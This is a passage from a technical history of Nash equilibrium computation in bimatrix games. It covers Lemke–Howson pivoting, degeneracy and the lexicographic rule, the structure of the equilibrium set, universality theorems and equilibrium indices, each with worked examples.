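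Every label has one variable in each polytope. The label T belongs to x₁ in P and to the slack s(T) in Q, and l belongs to s(l) in P and to y₁ in Q. In a pivot, one nonbasic variable enters, rising from 0 until some basic variable falls to 0 and leaves. Solving the leaving variable's equation for the entering variable, and substituting the result into the other equations, gives the system for the next vertex. The pivot picks up the leaving variable's label, so the variable with that label in the other polytope enters next. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* points out that only this rule for choosing the entering variable separates the algorithm from Dantzig's simplex algorithm for linear programs, where the entering variable is one that improves the objective.

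The minimum ratio test finds the leaving variable. As the entering variable rises, some basic variables fall, and the test divides the constant of each falling variable by its rate of decrease. The variable with the smallest ratio reaches 0 first, so it leaves. On the second edge in the 3 × 2 game, y₂ enters and the three slacks are 1 − 6y₂, 1 − 5y₂ and 1 − 3y₂. The ratios are 1/6, 1/5 and 1/3, so the slack of top leaves.

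When x₁ enters in the threat game, both ratios are 1/3. If s(r) leaves, the new system is

x₁ = 1/3 − (2/3)x₂ − (1/3)s(r)
s(l) = 0 + 2x₂ + s(r).

The variable s(l) is still basic, but its value is 0, so the vertex has a label, l, that does not come from a nonbasic variable. If a basic variable is 0 and the entering variable would lower it, the smallest ratio is 0. The pivot then changes the set of basic variables, called the basis, without moving the point. A series of such pivots may return to an earlier basis and repeat forever.

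### The lexicographic rule

To settle ties consistently, Lemke and Howson suggested treating the right-hand sides as slightly different from one another. The first inequality gets 1 + ε instead of 1, the second gets 1 + ε², and so on, where ε is positive and as small as necessary. If l comes before r in the threat game, the tied ratios become (1 + ε)/3 for l and (1 + ε²)/3 for r. Since ε² is smaller than ε, s(r) leaves, and the second equation of the new system becomes

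s(l) = ε − ε² + 2x₂ + s(r).

Its constant is now positive instead of 0.

For each basic variable, the program stores the constant followed by the coefficients of ε, ε² and so on, so it never has to give ε a value. For s(l), the list is (0, 1, −1). To compare two ratios, the program divides each list by the corresponding rate of decrease and orders the results like words in a dictionary, by the first entry in which they differ. This takes little extra computation, because the coefficients of the powers of ε are already available from the coefficients of the slack variables in the current equations.

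A list counts as positive if its first nonzero entry is positive. One of von Stengel's examples is (0, 3, −100, 2), which stands for 3ε − 100ε² + 2ε³. This is positive for every positive ε up to 0.03, but about −0.7 at ε = 0.1. A program that used a fixed number for ε could therefore get the sign wrong, and how small ε must be depends on the game.

The rule guarantees termination because each equation starts with its own power of ε. The coefficients of these powers initially form an identity matrix, and every pivot leaves the matrix invertible. An invertible matrix has no zero row, so for small ε no basic variable is 0. It also has no two proportional rows, so no two ratios tie. Each basis on the path therefore has a unique successor and predecessor, as each vertex pair does in a nondegenerate game. The algorithm thus cannot repeat a basis, and it stops because there are finitely many.

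At the end, setting ε to 0 changes the values of the basic variables but leaves every nonbasic variable at 0, so the final pair keeps all its labels and is an exact equilibrium of the original game. This extends the existence proof to degenerate games. Actually changing the numbers, as *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) describes, yields only an approximate equilibrium of the original game, though the error can be made as small as one likes.

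The rule makes the outcome unique, but it still depends on the order of the strategies, which is arbitrary. If r comes before l, s(l) leaves at the tie and the algorithm returns (T, l) instead of (B, r). Putting 1 + ε on the right of l's inequality has the same effect as dividing player 2's payoffs from l by 1 + ε. With l first, r is therefore slightly better than l even against T, and the only equilibrium of the nearby game is (B, r). With r first, l is slightly better against T, and the nearby game has three equilibria, one at (B, r) and one near each end of the segment.

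### Exact arithmetic

The lexicographic rule works only if the program can detect when two numbers are equal. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers such as 1/3, so a tie may appear as a small difference. *Integer Pivoting*, a textbook appendix with Python examples, computes the corners of a polygon with the numerical library SciPy and gets about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0 for the first coordinate of the corner (0, 1/3). A test for x₁ = 0 would miss a label there. Treating all tiny numbers as 0 may instead turn a small but real difference into a tie.

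Fractions are exact, but adding them requires the program to keep cancelling common factors. Integer pivoting avoids this by multiplying equations by whole numbers. In the threat game the equations for P are

3x₁ + s(l) = 1
3x₁ + 2x₂ + s(r) = 1.

Subtracting three times the second equation from three times the first removes x₁ and gives −6x₂ + 3s(l) − 3s(r) = 0, with an exact 0 on the right. The program stores all entries as integers of any length, with one more integer, here 3, as their common denominator. This denominator is the determinant of the matrix formed by the columns of the basic variables.

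### Equilibria that the path does not find

Shapley described the algorithm in *A Note on the Lemke-Howson Algorithm* as "an efficient computational method". It is often fast, but in *Unit Vector Games* (2015), Savani and von Stengel construct games in which the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of strategies. Each column of one player's table in these games contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so one labelled polytope can replace P and Q. The construction simplifies the one they published in 2006, and its games also take long to solve by trying out all supports. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved in 2013 that finding the equilibrium at the end of a given path is PSPACE-complete, and so much harder than finding an arbitrary equilibrium.

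A completed run returns a single pair of vertices and does not describe the component that contains it. If the result is (T, l), the output does not show that player 2 could shift up to half of her probability to r and remain in equilibrium. A basic variable equal to 0 indicates a tie, but ties also occur at isolated equilibria, such as the one in Nash's sixth example where both players choose their second option.

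Running the algorithm once for each label may still miss a whole component. In the threat game with l listed before r, all four labels lead to (B, r). If B or r is the missing label, the path reaches (B, r) without meeting a tie. If l is missing, the path passes through both ends of the segment, with x = (1/3, 0) and y first at (1, 0) and then at (1/2, 1/2). It does not stop at either end because the rule treats s(l) as ε − ε² instead of 0, so l still counts as missing.

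Unreachable equilibria also exist in games without ties. Theobald (2007), in *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games*, adapts an example that Aggarwal published in 1973:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | −28, 10 | −18, 30 |
| bottom | −8, 20 | −23, 15 |

If the missing label is top, player 1 starts with top, player 2's best response is right, and player 1's best response to right is top again, so the algorithm stops immediately at (top, right). The other three labels lead just as quickly to (top, right) or (bottom, left). No label leads from (0, 0) to the third equilibrium, in which each player uses the first option with probability 1/5. The sum of the two payoff tables has rank 1, so even games this close to zero-sum can have equilibria that the algorithm cannot reach from (0, 0).

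After finding one equilibrium, one can continue from it by dropping a different label. From (top, right), dropping bottom leads to the mixed equilibrium. But this does not always lead to a new equilibrium, as shown by an example of Robert Wilson's that Shapley published in 1974. The rows of player 1's payoff matrix are (0, 3, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and player 2 has the same payoffs with the roles exchanged. The game has one pure equilibrium, in which both players choose their third option, and two mixed equilibria, in which both play (1/3, 2/3, 0) or both play (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). Dropping any of the six labels at (0, 0) leads to the pure equilibrium, and dropping any label there leads back to (0, 0), so no sequence of runs that begins at (0, 0) reaches either mixed equilibrium.

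## 1974–1981: The equilibrium set as a union of convex pieces

The Lemke–Howson algorithm finds one equilibrium. Between 1974 and 1981, Millham, Winkels and Jansen described the whole set. They built on Nash's sub-solutions S × T. Nash had proved that finitely many linear inequalities define S and T, but only for solvable games. Millham returned to these products, also called maximal Nash subsets, in *On Nash Subsets of Bimatrix Games* (1974). Winkels (1979) gave an algorithm for finding all equilibria, and Jansen (1981) studied the maximal Nash subsets. Vigeral and Viossat (2016), in *Semi-algebraic sets and equilibria of binary games*, credit Jansen with the result that the equilibria of every bimatrix game form a finite union of convex polytopes.

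### The structure theorem

Labels give a short proof. For a set I of labels, let P(I) be the set of points of P that have every label in I. This set is either empty or a face of P. Define Q(J) in the same way.

*Apart from the pair (0, 0), and after rescaling, the Nash equilibria of a bimatrix game are the union of all products P(I) × Q(J) in which I and J together contain every label.*

If (x, y) is an equilibrium, let I be the set of labels of x and J the set of labels of y. Together they contain every label, and (x, y) lies in P(I) × Q(J). Conversely, any pair in such a product is completely labelled, so it is an equilibrium or (0, 0). A product that contains (0, 0) contains no other pair. The point 0 of P has only the row labels and the point 0 of Q has only the column labels, so for such a product I must consist of all rows and J of all columns. Then 0 is the only point in P(I) and the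 only point in Q(J).

The union is finite because there are finitely many sets of labels. Taking J to be the set of labels missing from I is enough, which leaves at most 2^(m+n) products. Rescaling preserves convexity because it turns a weighted average of points of P into a weighted average of the corresponding mixed strategies, though with different weights.

Many of these products lie inside larger ones, and those that do not are exactly the maximal Nash subsets. The proof uses the fact that a weighted average of points, with all weights positive, has a label only if every one of the points has it. A point has a label when the corresponding inequality holds with equality there, and if that inequality is strict at one of the points, it is strict at the average.

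Let S × T be a maximal Nash subset, viewed in P and Q. By averaging enough points of S, we obtain an x whose only labels are those shared by all points of S, and we choose y in T the same way. Since (x, y) is an equilibrium, every label is shared by all points of S or by all points of T. The labels shared throughout S define a face of P, and those shared throughout T define a face of Q. The product of these faces consists of equilibria and contains S × T, so it equals S × T by maximality.

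*Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* (2025) gives a version of the theorem for constrained games, in which each player must choose from a given set of strategies. This version uses faces of the region above each player's best-response payoff function instead of faces of P and Q.

### A finite list that describes every equilibrium

Every equilibrium is an average of extreme equilibria, which are the completely labelled pairs of vertices other than (0, 0). However, an average of extreme equilibria need not be an equilibrium. In the threat game, for example, (T, l) and (B, r) are both extreme equilibria, but the pair halfway between them is not an equilibrium. To describe the equilibrium set, we therefore also need to know which extreme equilibria can be averaged to give other equilibria.

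Equilibria can be averaged when every cross-pairing of their strategies is also an equilibrium. Suppose U is a set of vertices of P and V is a set of vertices of Q, and every pair of a vertex from U and a vertex from V is completely labelled. Then any weighted average x of U and any weighted average y of V also form an equilibrium. If x and y both lacked some label, then some vertex in U and some vertex in V would also both lack it, so that pair would not be completely labelled.

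This turns the problem into one about a graph, with a node for each vertex of P and each vertex of Q, and an edge between two nodes if their vertices form an extreme equilibrium. A clique here consists of a set U of nodes from one side and a set V from the other, with every node in U joined to every node in V. The cliques not contained in any larger clique give the maximal Nash subsets.

Software can therefore print an infinite set of equilibria in a few lines. For Bagwell's game, in which player 2 sees player 1's choice, the program of Savani and von Stengel lists four extreme equilibria and numbers each player's strategies in them. It then prints {1} × {1, 2} and {2} × {3, 4}. The first product means that player 1's strategy 1, B, forms an equilibrium with any mixture of player 2's strategies 1 and 2. Those two strategies are the equal mixture of lb and rb, and rb alone.

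### How pieces join into components

Two maximal Nash subsets S × T and S′ × T′ intersect exactly when S and S′ have a strategy in common and so do T and T′. If they intersect, they share an extreme equilibrium. In P, the intersection of the faces P(I) and P(I′) consists of the points that have all the labels in I and I′, so it is also a face and has a vertex. The same holds in Q.

Each piece is convex and therefore connected, so it lies inside a single component. Since there are finitely many pieces and each component contains at least one, there are finitely many components.

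The graph of extreme equilibria also shows which pieces belong to the same component. If (x, y) and (x, y′) are equilibria, so is every pair on the segment between them, because expected payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. Two extreme equilibria belong to the same component exactly when a chain of extreme equilibria connects them, with only one player's strategy changing at each step.

### Two segments that meet at a corner

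Touching pieces already occur in a game with two rows and two columns.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here A = B = [[1, 1], [1, 0]], so both players earn 1 unless they choose the bottom row and the right column, where both earn 0. Both polytopes are triangles with vertices (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Polytope | Vertex | Labels | Mixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
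| P | (1, 0) | B, L, R | T |
| P | (0, 1) | T, L | row B |
| Q | (1, 0) | T, B, R | L |
| Q | (0, 1) | T, L | R |

The strategy T lacks only the label T, which both L and R have. The strategy B lacks the labels B and R, and only L has both. The extreme equilibria are therefore (T, L), (T, R) and (B, L). They form two maximal cliques, each of which gives a line segment of equilibria. On one segment, player 1 plays T and player 2 mixes L and R in any proportion. On the other, player 2 plays L and player 1 mixes T and B in any proportion. The segments meet at (T, L).

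Payoffs confirm this. Let p be the probability of row B and q the probability of column R. Player 1 earns 1 from T and 1 − q from row B, so he can use row B only if q = 0. By symmetry, player 2 can use R only if p = 0. The equilibria are exactly the pairs with

pq = 0,

which are two adjacent sides of the square of strategy pairs. This component is not convex. Halfway between (T, R) and (row B, L) lies the pair p = q = 1/2, where player 1 earns 3/4 and could earn 1 by switching to T.

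At (T, L), the labels B and R each occur twice, so each player has an unplayed best response. Player 2 can start to use column R, or player 1 can start to use row B. If player 2 starts to use R, row B stops being a best response, so player 1 can no longer use it in equilibrium.

### Payoffs along a component

Both players earn 1 everywhere on this component, but a small change to the payoff matrices makes their payoffs vary across it. Theobald notes that adding a constant to one column of A, or to one row of B, leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. Adding a constant to a column of A changes player 1's expected payoff by the same amount whichever row he picks, so his best responses stay the same.

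If we add 2 to player 1's payoffs in column R, his rows become (1, 3) and (1, 2). The equilibria are still the same two segments. Along the segment where player 1 chooses T, he earns 1 + 2q, which rises from 1 to 3 as player 2 moves from L to R, while player 2 earns 1 throughout. If we also add 2 to player 2's payoffs in row B, she earns 1 + 2p along the other segment, and the equilibrium payoffs form two segments that meet at (1, 1).

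At an equilibrium (x, y) in a maximal Nash subset S × T, player 1's payoff is the most he can earn against y, so it depends only on y, and likewise player 2's payoff depends only on x. Since x and y range independently over S and T, the payoff pairs fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, which may shrink to a segment or a point. In Nash's fourth example, where neither player can affect their own payoff, this rectangle is the unit square. The set of all equilibrium payoffs is thus a finite union of such rectangles. Vigeral and Viossat cite Lehrer and colleagues (2011) for the converse, that every nonempty finite union of such rectangles is the set of equilibrium payoffs of some bimatrix game.

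### A closed ring of equilibria

In the next game, each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. Both earn −1 if they choose the same number and 0 otherwise.

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| row 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

Player 1's payoff from row i is −yᵢ, so his best responses are the numbers player 2 is least likely to choose. If player 2 leaves some number unused, player 1 therefore uses only numbers that she does not, and the two supports are disjoint. Conversely, any pair of strategies with disjoint supports is an equilibrium, because both players earn 0, the highest payoff in the table.

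If instead player 2 uses all three numbers, all three must be best responses to x. That requires x₁ = x₂ = x₃, so player 1 plays (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). All three rows must then be best responses to y, which makes y uniform as well. Each player earns −1/3 in this equilibrium.

Three numbers leave few ways to choose disjoint supports. Either each player uses one number, which gives six pure equilibria, or one player uses one number and the other mixes the remaining two, which gives six segments. Starting with player 1 at 1 and player 2 at 2, we can follow the segments through the pure equilibria

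(1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 1), (3, 1), (3, 2)

and back to (1, 2). At each step one player moves to the number that nobody was using. Every pure equilibrium lies on exactly two segments, so the six segments form a closed ring. The uniform mixture is not on it, and it is an isolated equilibrium.

To find the same set from labels, we add 2 to every payoff, so that best-response payoffs are positive. Let r1, r2 and r3 be the row labels and c1, c2 and c3 the column labels. The nonzero vertices of P are these:

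| Vertex of P | Labels | Mixed strategy |
|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 0, 0) | r2, r3, c2, c3 | row 1 |
| (0, 1/2, 0) | r1, r3, c1, c3 | row 2 |
| (0, 0, 1/2) | r1, r2, c1, c2 | row 3 |
| (1/5, 1/5, 1/5) | c1, c2, c3 | uniform |

P consists of two triangular pyramids joined at their bases, with tips at 0 and (1/5, 1/5, 1/5). Four facets meet at each corner of the shared base, so the extra labels come from the shape of the polytope, not from dominated strategies. Q looks the same, with r and c exchanged. For example, column 2 has the labels r1, r3, c1 and c3.

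Row 1 lacks the labels r1 and c1. Columns 2 and 3 have both, and column 1 has neither. In general, a row and a column form an extreme equilibrium exactly when their numbers differ, which gives six extreme equilibria. Player 1's uniform strategy lacks all three row labels, and only player 2's uniform strategy has them all, so this pair is the seventh. In the graph, the first six equilibria are edges that form a hexagon, and the seventh is a separate edge. Any two rows are joined to only one common column, so no clique has two vertices on each side, and every maximal Nash subset in the hexagon is a segment.

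At the pure equilibrium (1, 2), the repeated labels are r3 and c3, because 3 is an unplayed best response for both players. Either player can shift probability to 3, but if both did, they would sometimes both play it. Game theorists began studying whether such a ring survives small changes in the payoffs in the 1980s.

### Other definitions of an extreme equilibrium

The term "extreme equilibrium" does not always have the same meaning, as the uniform mixture in this game shows. *Semidefinite Programming and Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2017) defines it as an equilibrium that is not a convex combination of other equilibria. The uniform mixture is a pair of vertices, but it is not extreme in this sense, because averaging the six pure equilibria of the ring with equal weights gives each player the strategy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A list of extreme equilibria under this definition would include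 only the six pure equilibria and would miss the component containing the uniform mixture.

*Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* avoids the problem by including the payoffs among the coordinates being averaged. The six pure equilibria all have payoffs of 0, so no average of them has the uniform mixture's payoff of −1/3, and the mixture counts as extreme.

For some purposes the difference does not matter. The 2017 paper proves that some extreme equilibrium has the highest total payoff among all equilibria. Suppose an equilibrium (x, y) is an average of other equilibria. Player 1's payoff is the largest entry of Ay, and the largest entry of an average of vectors is at most the average of their largest entries. Player 1's payoff at (x, y) is therefore no higher than the average of player 1's payoffs in the other equilibria. The same is true for player 2, so at least one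 of those equilibria has a total payoff at least as high as that of (x, y).

### Which shapes a component can have

Equilibria can also form closed surfaces of higher dimension than a ring. Suppose the players choose among n numbers instead of three, again earning −1 if they match and 0 otherwise. By the same argument, the equilibria are the uniform mixture for both players and all pairs of mixed strategies (x, y) with disjoint supports. The difference x − y determines such a pair, because its positive entries come from x and its negative ones from y. These differences are exactly the vectors whose entries sum to 0 and whose positive entries sum to 1, and they form the surface of a convex polytope of dimension n − 1.

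For n = 2 this surface is two points, the two pure equilibria of a nondegenerate game. For n = 3 it is the hexagon. For n = 4 it is the surface of a cuboctahedron, a solid with 12 corners, 8 triangular faces and 6 square faces. The corners are the pure equilibria. On a triangular face, one player uses a single number and the other mixes the remaining three. On a square face, each player mixes two numbers.

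A connected set of equilibria in a two-player game can have holes of any kind. The construction starts with a connected shape made of finitely many corners, segments, triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues, joined along common faces. Player 1 names a corner, and player 2 names a piece that is not a face of a larger one. Both earn 1 if the corner belongs to the piece and 0 otherwise.

The players earn 1 for certain if every corner that player 1 uses belongs to every piece that player 2 uses. All of player 1's corners must then belong to a common piece, and his mixture corresponds to a point of that piece. His strategies in these equilibria form exactly the given shape. For each of them, player 2's matching strategies form a convex set, so including them neither creates nor closes holes. These equilibria also form a component of their own. When both players always have equal payoffs,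 the payoff on a maximal Nash subset depends on neither x nor y. It is therefore constant on each component, so no equilibrium with a lower payoff can be connected to these.

If the shape is the outline of a triangle, this is the ring game with 1 added to every payoff. A torus, the surface of a ring-shaped tube, can be built from 14 triangles with seven corners in total, so some 7 × 14 game has a component with the holes of a torus.

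In two-player games, components always consist of flat pieces, but with a third player they can curve. Suppose players 1 and 2 always earn 0 and choose their first options with probabilities p and q. Player 3 earns 0 from one option. Her other option gives her 3/4 if players 1 and 2 both choose their first options and −1/4 otherwise, which is pq − 1/4 on average. She mixes only when pq = 1/4, and any mixing probability is then optimal, so the equilibrium set contains a curved surface and cannot be a finite union of polytopes.

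In *Universality of Nash Equilibria* (2003), Datta used such products to prove that every real algebraic variety is isomorphic to the set of totally mixed equilibria of some three-player game. A real algebraic variety is the set of real solutions of finitely many polynomial equations, and an equilibrium is totally mixed if every player gives every pure strategy positive probability. Isomorphism here is loose enough to allow extra dimensions.

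In the construction, the probabilities of player 1 stand for the unknowns, and player 3's indifference conditions contain products of the other two players' probabilities. Each condition fixes one of player 2's probabilities as an unknown times an earlier probability, plus a constant, up to rescaling. A chain of such steps evaluates a polynomial by repeated multiplication and addition. For m equations in n unknowns, with no unknown raised to a power above d, the players need n + 1, D − m + 1 and D + 1 strategies, where

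D = m((1 + d)ⁿ − 1).

A circle is defined by one equation of degree 2 in two unknowns, so D = 8 and the players have 3, 8 and 9 strategies. Datta also gives a version in which every player has only two strategies. This version needs nd + m players, or five for the circle.

These results leave open what the equilibria in which some strategy has probability zero look like. Balkenborg and Vermeulen (2012), in *Universality of Nash Components*, studied the components of the equilibrium set in games where n players have two strategies each and always receive the same payoff, either 0 or 1. The strategy combinations form an n-dimensional cube whose corners are the pure combinations. The combinations that earn 1 for certain form a union of faces, which includes every face whose corners all earn 1. Balkenborg and Vermeulen proved that this union consists of whole components.

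The condition on faces explains why some shapes need more players. The outline of a square cannot occur with two players in such a game, because if all four corners earn 1, then so does every mixture, and the set includes the whole square. A ring is possible with three players if they all earn 1 unless all three make the same choice. They are then certain to earn 1 exactly when two players make opposite choices for sure, whatever the third does. These outcomes make up six edges of the cube, which form a hexagon. In the only other equilibrium, everyone mixes equally and the payoff is 3/4, so the equilibrium set has the same form as in the two-player ring game.

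Balkenborg and Vermeulen show that every connected shape built from finitely many polytopes is, up to homeomorphism (continuous deformation without tearing or gluing), a component of the equilibrium set of some game with enough players. A classical theorem extends this to all connected compact semi-algebraic sets. A set is semi-algebraic if it can be defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The equilibrium set of any finite game is compact and semi-algebraic, so its components have no topological restrictions beyond those that follow from the definition of equilibrium.

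Vigeral and Viossat take any nonempty compact semi-algebraic set E in the n-dimensional cube and, without using deformation, construct a game in which the equilibrium strategies of the first n players form exactly E. Every player has two strategies, top and bottom. To make a player's probability of top equal a number z between 0 and 1, they use two players, α and β. Player α earns z by playing top and β's probability of top by playing bottom. Player β earns α's probability of top by playing top and z by playing bottom. If α played top with a probability above z, β would choose top for certain, and α would then strictly prefer bottom, a contradiction. A probability below z leads to a similar contradiction.

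Since z may itself be a product of other players' probabilities, further pairs of players can compute powers. Additional players check the inequalities that define E, and if the first n players are outside E, one last player pushes them towards a fixed point inside it. No equilibrium can therefore lie outside E. If E is a union of a sets, each given by b polynomial inequalities of degree at most d in each variable, the total number of players is at most

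1 + ab + n(3 + 2 log₂ d).

For a circle, written as two inequalities of degree 2, the bound is 13. Yehuda John Levy independently proved essentially the same theorem and showed that three additional players are enough if they may have more than two strategies.

The set E describes only the first n players' strategies. In *On the topology of the set of Nash equilibria*, Balkenborg and Vermeulen (2019) proved the corresponding result for complete equilibria, that every nonempty compact semi-algebraic set is homeomorphic to the set of all equilibria of some game.

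| Result | Sets obtained | Where they appear | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta | real algebraic varieties, up to isomorphism | totally mixed equilibria | 3, or nd + m with two strategies each |
| Balkenborg and Vermeulen, 2012 | connected compact semi-algebraic sets, up to homeomorphism | one component | depends on the set, two strategies each |
| Vigeral and Viossat | nonempty compact semi-algebraic sets in the n-dimensional cube, exactly | equilibrium strategies of n of the players | at most 1 + ab + n(3 + 2 log₂ d), two strategies each |
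| Balkenborg and Vermeulen, 2019 | nonempty compact semi-algebraic sets, up to homeomorphism | all equilibria | no limit stated |

In each of these constructions, the number of players or the number of strategies grows with the complexity of the set. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) lists as an open problem whether any universality result holds when both numbers are fixed.

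## 1974–1997: The index of an equilibrium component

In 1974 Shapley assigned each equilibrium of a nondegenerate bimatrix game an index of either +1 or −1. Over the next two decades, game theorists extended the index to the equilibrium components of degenerate games, where it can be any integer. In both cases, the indices in a game add up to +1.

### Shapley's formula

Take an equilibrium (x, y) of a nondegenerate game with positive payoffs. Let I be the support of x and J the support of y. Both have the same size k, so the blocks A_IJ and B_IJ of the payoff tables are square. The index of the equilibrium is

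(−1)^(k+1) × the sign of det A_IJ · det B_IJ.

Neither determinant is zero, because nondegeneracy makes the rows of A_IJ and the columns of B_IJ linearly independent. For a pure equilibrium, k = 1 and each block is a single positive number, so the index is +1. Von Schemde points out in *A Geometric-Combinatorial Approach to Index and Stability in Bimatrix Games* that Shapley's formula had the opposite sign. The version used here also gives +1 to any equilibrium that is the only one in its game.

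Von Stengel's 3 × 2 game has these indices:

| Rows used | Columns used | det A_IJ | det B_IJ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom | left | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| middle, bottom | left, right | −9 | −8 | −1 |
| top, middle | left, right | −12 | 2 | +1 |

Some payoffs in this game are 0, but the formula still works because all best-response payoffs are positive. If player 1 earns u in the equilibrium, adding c to all his payoffs multiplies det A_IJ by (u + c)/u, so its sign stays the same as long as u and u + c are both positive. In matching pennies, u and both determinants are 0. Adding 2 to every payoff changes the determinants to −8 and 8, which gives the game's only equilibrium the index +1.

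### Opposite signs at the two ends of a path

A Lemke–Howson path always joins two completely labelled pairs of opposite index. Von Schemde illustrates the reason with a planar map that has regions 1, 2 and 3. A walker follows the border between regions 2 and 3, with 2 on the left and 3 on the right. Region 1 is behind the walker at the start and ahead at the end, so the labels 1, 2, 3 run clockwise around the starting point and anticlockwise around the end point.

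*Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* proves the general case with determinants. The proof treats (x, y) as a single point with m + n coordinates. Each of the point's labels comes from a facet of the polytope, and each facet has an outward normal vector. At a completely labelled pair, these vectors, ordered by label, form the columns of a square matrix. Two kinds of step along the path change the sign of this matrix's determinant.

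1. Moving along an edge exchanges one facet for another. The point moves away from the old facet and towards the new one, so replacing the old vector by the new one in the same column reverses the sign.
2. If the new facet has the missing label, the path ends. Otherwise its label is a duplicate, and its vector is in the column of the missing label. Swapping it with the older vector of the same label reverses the sign again. The older vector is now in the column where the next edge will replace it.

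A path with s edges has s − 1 swaps, so the sign changes 2s − 1 times, an odd number. In the 3 × 2 game, the path whose missing label is middle has four edges and three swaps.

At an equilibrium, the vectors for unused strategies have only one nonzero entry each, so the determinant reduces to the two blocks in Shapley's formula, up to a sign that is the same for the whole game. The artificial equilibrium (0, 0) corresponds to k = 0, and the formula gives it the index −1 if we count the determinant of an empty block as 1. Since every path has one end of each sign, the indices of all ends add up to 0. Leaving out (0, 0) gives the result for equilibria:

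*The indices of the equilibria of a nondegenerate bimatrix game add up to +1.*

This strengthens the oddness theorem. For example, a game with p pure equilibria must have at least p − 1 equilibria of index −1, all of them mixed.

The index also explains why the algorithm misses some equilibria. Every path from (0, 0) ends at an equilibrium of index +1. In Theobald's 2 × 2 example, both pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1, so no path from (0, 0) leads to the mixed one, whichever label is missing. An equilibrium of index +1 may also be unreachable from (0, 0). In Wilson's 3 × 3 game, the mixed equilibrium with three strategies per player has index +1, but for every missing label, the path from it leads to the other mixed equilibrium, which has index −1.

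The direction of the paths matters for computational complexity. Finding one equilibrium, no matter which, is complete for the class PPAD, whose standard problem is to find any other end of a path in an enormous directed graph, given one such end. In PPADS, the answer must be an end where a path arrives. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, proved that finding an equilibrium of index +1 in a nondegenerate game is complete for PPADS. Every problem in PPAD is also in PPADS, but nobody knows whether the converse holds.

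### Making an equilibrium unique

The sign of an equilibrium's index can be described in terms of strategies alone. Hofbauer and Myerson conjectured that, in generic games, an equilibrium has index +1 if and only if it can be made unique by adding strategies that are inferior replies to it. Von Schemde and von Stengel proved this for bimatrix games, and *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) extended the proof to isolated equilibria of all finite games.

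As an example, take a game in which both players earn 1 if they both choose their first option or both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. Add a third row for player 1:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| middle | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| new row | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The new row is an inferior reply to left, so (top, left) is still an equilibrium. The new row earns more than middle if player 2 plays right with positive probability, and top earns more than middle if she does not. Player 1 therefore never plays middle in equilibrium. Against the two remaining rows, left is always better for player 2, so (top, left) is the only equilibrium.

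The original game also has a mixed equilibrium of index −1, in which both players choose each option with probability 1/2. Adding inferior strategies cannot make this equilibrium unique. It would still use the same rows and columns, so its index would still be −1, whereas a unique equilibrium has index +1.

### Counting turns around a component

Shapley's formula does not apply to a segment of equilibria. Kontogiannis and colleagues point out that the game with all payoffs zero has no isolated equilibrium that could be given a sign. The extension to components starts from a map like the one Nash used in 1951, which fixes every equilibrium and moves every other strategy pair.

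In a 2 × 2 game, the strategy pairs fill a square. We draw an arrow from each pair to its image under the map, so only equilibria have arrows of length zero. We then draw a closed curve around one component, with no other equilibria on or inside the curve. The index of the component is the number of full turns the arrows make as we go once round the curve, with a minus sign if they turn in the opposite direction to us. In larger games, a higher-dimensional sphere replaces the curve, and the corresponding number is the local degree of the map.

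We can carry this out for the threat game. Let p, the probability of row B, be the horizontal coordinate and q, the probability of column r, the vertical one. Player 1 gains 2q − 1 by playing row B instead of T, and player 2 gains 2p by playing r instead of l. A suitable map sends

(p, q) to (p + 2q − 1, q + 2p),

or to the nearest point of the square if this lies outside. The segment of equilibria is on the left edge of the square, with p = 0 and q between 0 and 1/2, so a curve around it has to leave the square. For a point outside, we first find the nearest point of the square and then apply the map to that point.

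To the right of the segment, player 2 prefers r, so the arrows point at least partly upwards. Just above the segment, player 1 prefers row B, so they point partly to the right. Outside the square, the arrows point back in, to the right on the left side and upwards below. No arrow on the curve points directly left, directly down, or anywhere in between. Since this quarter of all directions is missing, the arrows cannot make a full turn, and the index of the segment is 0. Around (B, r), all arrows point back towards the corner. They turn once as we go round it, so its index is +1.

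### The structure theorem

In 1986, Kohlberg and Mertens found another way to define the index, by considering all games of a given size at once. Von Schemde illustrates their idea with a family of games G(t), where t is any real number. Each player earns 1 − t if both choose their first option, t if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise.

In every equilibrium of G(t), both players choose their first option with the same probability p. The equilibrium p = 1 exists for t ≤ 1, and p = 0 exists for t ≥ 0. For t between 0 and 1 there is also a mixed equilibrium with p = t. If we plot p against t, these equilibria form a single Z-shaped curve. It runs right along p = 1 until t = 1, turns back left along p = t until t = 0, and then runs right along p = 0. The index is +1 where the curve runs right and −1 where it runs left. For any t strictly between 0 and 1, the curve passes above t twice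 running right and once running left, so the indices add up to +1.

At t = 0 the game is Nash's sixth example. Its second equilibrium, which Nash described as an instance of instability, lies at a corner of the Z. This equilibrium disappears when t is negative and splits into two equilibria with indices +1 and −1 when t is positive, so its index is 0.

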